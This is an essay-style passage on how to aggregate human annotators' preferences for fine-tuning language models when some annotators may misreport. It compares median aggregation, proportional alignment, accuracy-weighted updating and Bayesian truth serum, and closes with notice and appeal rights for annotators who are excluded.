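Here $n$ is the number of labels per annotator, $d$ the number of features, $k$ the number of annotators, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ a constant. Quadrupling the number of labels per annotator halves the bound. The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the annotator's pairs provide good evidence about every policy that might result, including those that only a lie would produce. Annotators can't change $\kappa_i$ by lying, because the developer chooses the pairs.

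The paper also bounds how far average welfare falls below the best possible. One part of that bound shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The other part comes from estimation error and is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic terms. If the number of annotators doubles, keeping this part constant requires about four times as many labels from each.

The assumption of independent features is hard to satisfy for text. An answer that covers more considerations is usually longer, so a policy can't maximise coverage and minimise length at once. The March 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments, so the size of the remaining incentive to lie is unknown for a real language model.

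### What the median costs an honest minority

Suppose seven annotators hold position 0 on some feature and three hold position 2. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 0. The median would still be 0 if the three held position 200 or had never taken part, so using the median gives an honest 30% of the annotators no influence on this feature.

If these positions are weights, the loss is easy to avoid in principle. Adding the feature would please three people and make no one worse off, since the seven don't care about it. But the plausible medians lie on both sides of zero, so the pessimistic step leaves the feature at its neutral level.

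Hiring more annotators doesn't bring the median closer to the mean here. With 700 people at 0 and 300 at 2, the mean is still 0.6 and the median still 0. This contradicts the part of the welfare bound that is supposed to vanish as the number of annotators grows. In the 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean. That holds when the weights are distributed symmetrically around the mean, but not when a minority cares a lot and the majority is indifferent. The guarantee against misreporting doesn't use this lemma.

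The median resists manipulation for the same reason that the three don't affect it. Each person gets one vote on the direction of a feature, regardless of how much they care, so three liars who reported 2 would have no effect either. A minority can still decide the outcome when the others are split. If four people have a weight of -1, three have 1 and three have 2, six of the ten favour the feature and the median is 1. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify to the losing side when they have a chance to win votes on other issues; a group that is outvoted on every feature it cares about has no such chance.

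### Giving each view its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which the system gives each answer in proportion to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, the system gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. Standard RLHF, if its score maximization is unconstrained, gives A every time.

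With more than two answers, the method has to infer how many people rank each one first. It takes the share of annotators who prefer answer $i$ to each alternative and uses the lowest of these shares, $u_i$. Anyone whose favourite is $i$ prefers it to every alternative, so the share who rank it first can't be higher than $u_i$. The system then gives answer $i$ with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

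Suppose 50% of annotators rank the answers A > B > C, 30% rank them B > A > C, and 20% rank them C > B > A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Upper limit $u_i$ | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| How often the system gives it | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| The same, if A's supporters falsely rank B last | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The upper limits add to 1.2, which guarantees every answer at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its proportional share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. The guarantee can be much weaker in other cases. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method based only on comparisons can always guarantee more than $2/M$ of the proportional share, which is 10% for 20 answers.

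The last row of the table shows that lying can still pay. A's supporters raise their answer from 41.7% to 50% by pretending to like C better than B. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a true share $w$ can't raise its favourite above

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \;\le\; \frac{1+w}{2}$$

For A's supporters, the tighter limit on the left is exactly 50%, so they gain as much as the theorem allows. Their lie happens to make the result perfectly proportional here. Under the looser limit on the right, a group of 30% could reach at most 65%.

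In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting by one group raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and about 0.09 points under a version of the new method that leans somewhat towards popular answers. Proportionality made the system's choices less popular overall. The fully proportional version beat a random choice of film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF, but it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some films nothing. Results with a small language model were less clear. When the researchers divided users by expertise, the worst-off group received 14% of its proportional share with the new method and 13% with direct preference optimization.

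The limit on manipulation assumes that the group's size is genuine, so it doesn't protect against people who inflate that size. If 70 annotators prefer A and 30 prefer B, adding 20 fake accounts that choose B raises B's probability under the proportional rule from 30% to 42%. A majority vote would still choose A every time, although with 41 fake accounts it would always choose B. Because even a few fake accounts have an effect under the proportional rule, a developer who uses it needs good identity checks, such as checking payment details.

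Proportionality also suits some questions better than others. If 30% of annotators prefer a different tone for a reply, using that tone 30% of the time may be fair, but a model that handled questions about the safe dose of a medicine this way would give wrong answers in proportion to how many annotators believed them.

### Rewarding reports that prove accurate

Developers can also try to make honesty pay. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, propose a rule that adjusts each worker's influence over time. In every round, workers report how likely they think it is that one of two answers is right. The platform averages the reports using the workers' current weights, trains on the result, and later finds out which answer was right. It then updates worker $i$'s weight:

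$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1-\alpha\,E_i^t\big)$$

$E_i^t$ is the worker's average squared error in round $t$, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly errors reduce the weight. A worker who believes an answer is 60% likely to be right keeps the highest expected weight by reporting 60%, which gives an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for reporting 80% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

Hao and Duan prove that the platform's total squared error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single worker by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, where $N$ is the number of workers. With 50 workers, this bound averages 0.19 per round over 500 rounds and 0.019 over 50,000. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

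The truth in this model is a physical fact that the platform can check afterwards, such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors can detect. For such questions, the rule rewards a minority that is right. If only one driver reports a clear road and the road was clear, that driver loses no weight and everyone else loses some.

Questions of taste have no such reference. If a developer uses the majority's label instead, the rule rewards people for predicting the majority. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, each round has one pair, and an annotator reports every preference with certainty. If they disagree with the majority on 30 of 100 pairs, their weight falls to $0.9^{30}$, or 4% of the weight of someone who always agrees. A sincere dissenter could avoid this loss by conforming. Hao and Duan show that the rule tolerates occasional mistakes in checking the truth, but they assume random mistakes,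 whereas this reference always matches the majority. They also prove that Dawid-Skene-type reliability estimates can reward strategic workers for siding with the majority.

The proof of honesty also assumes that workers care only about their own weight or payment. An annotator who wants to steer a chatbot's politics could build up weight by answering traffic questions accurately, then use it on political questions. They may be willing to accept a lower weight afterwards.

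### Bayesian truth serum

Some payment schemes don't need a right answer. One of them is Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004 as a way to reward truthful reports about subjective matters. Each annotator chooses an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each one. Their score is

$$\log\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a} \;+\; \sum_k \bar x_k \log\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the annotator's own answer, $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$, $y_k$ is the annotator's prediction of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The left part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The right part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Some versions give the two parts different weights.

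The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B. Those who prefer A predict that 20% will choose B, and those who prefer B predict 35%. The table shows the actual value of the left part of the score and the value each group would expect if it knew the other group's prediction.

| | For answering A | For answering B |
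|---|---|---|
| Expected by someone who prefers A | +0.04 | -0.11 |
| Expected by someone who prefers B | -0.13 | +0.36 |
| Actual score | -0.07 | +0.24 |

Both kinds of annotator expect to do better by telling the truth. The minority earns more than the majority because its view is more common than people predicted, so this score can reward sincere dissent, unlike a score based on agreement.

The advantage disappears if people overestimate the minority. If A's supporters predict 35% for B and B's supporters predict 45%, B scores -0.23 and A scores +0.12. A sincere dissenter who learns this from earlier payments has a reason to switch to A. If everyone knows B's share is exactly 30%, both answers score zero, so the payment gives no reason to be honest or dishonest.

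Prelec's result also requires many respondents, and honesty is each respondent's best choice only if the others are honest too. Preference datasets often have three to five judgments per pair, which is too few to reliably estimate the share of annotators who prefer each response. A developer could use the scheme on a small set of pairs that hundreds of people judge, but would have to pay for the extra predictions.

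A payment must also outweigh what the annotator stands to gain from the trained system. In the example, an annotator who prefers A but wants the system to give B expects to lose 0.15 points by lying, or 1.5 cents at 10 cents a point. That might deter an indifferent annotator, but not a company that wants its products recommended.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

An excluded annotator may have lost income because of a statistical error, which they can correct only if they know what happened. The developer should at least tell them which subject the decision concerns, what kind of check they failed, whether they will still be paid for finished work, and how to contest the decision. A notice such as "Your answers to repeated questions differed more often than our limit allows" gives an honest person something to dispute, unlike "Your work did not meet our quality standards."

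Explanations can help people evade the next check, which is the usual objection to giving them. Someone who knows which pairs are repeats can memorise their answers, and someone who knows how the stake test works can lie in every batch. An and Du's warning about people who understand the aggregation rule also applies, but the risk differs between rules. A developer can publish a cap, a vote on each question or the median method in full, because knowing how they work gives annotators little or no reason to lie. The proportional rule is riskier to publish if the developer can't detect fake accounts.

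For detection tests, the developer can disclose the type of evidence without revealing the exact threshold or the identity of unused test pairs. If an appeal requires showing the annotator particular pairs, the developer can retire those pairs afterwards. Evidence about linked accounts needs more care because it may reveal other people's payment details, but the developer should at least tell the annotator that it suspects a link and give them a chance to explain it, since two members of one household may share a bank account.

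The best way to decide an appeal is to retest the annotator on new pairs, with a reviewer who doesn't know the original result. In the earlier example with 1,000 annotators, the stake test flags 16 strategists and 49 honest people. If they all appeal and the new test has the same 5% error rate, about 47 of the honest annotators are cleared. If half of the strategists have learned how to pass, eight of them are also readmitted. That is probably a good trade if a cap limits what those eight can do.

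Secrecy can also distort the answers of the annotators who remain. If they see colleagues disappear without explanation, they may conclude that unusual answers are dangerous and start giving the expected ones. The developer would then lose sincere dissent from people no filter had flagged, and comparing the data before and after filtering would not reveal the loss.

The grounds for an appeal should depend on the annotator's role. If annotators are hired to apply company policy, the appeal should decide whether their labels followed it, and sincere disagreement with the policy doesn't excuse labels that broke it. If annotators represent the public, the developer should have to show misconduct, such as running duplicate accounts, because an unusual view is no reason to remove someone. The developer should also replace anyone it removes with someone from the same part of the population, so that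 the group stays representative.
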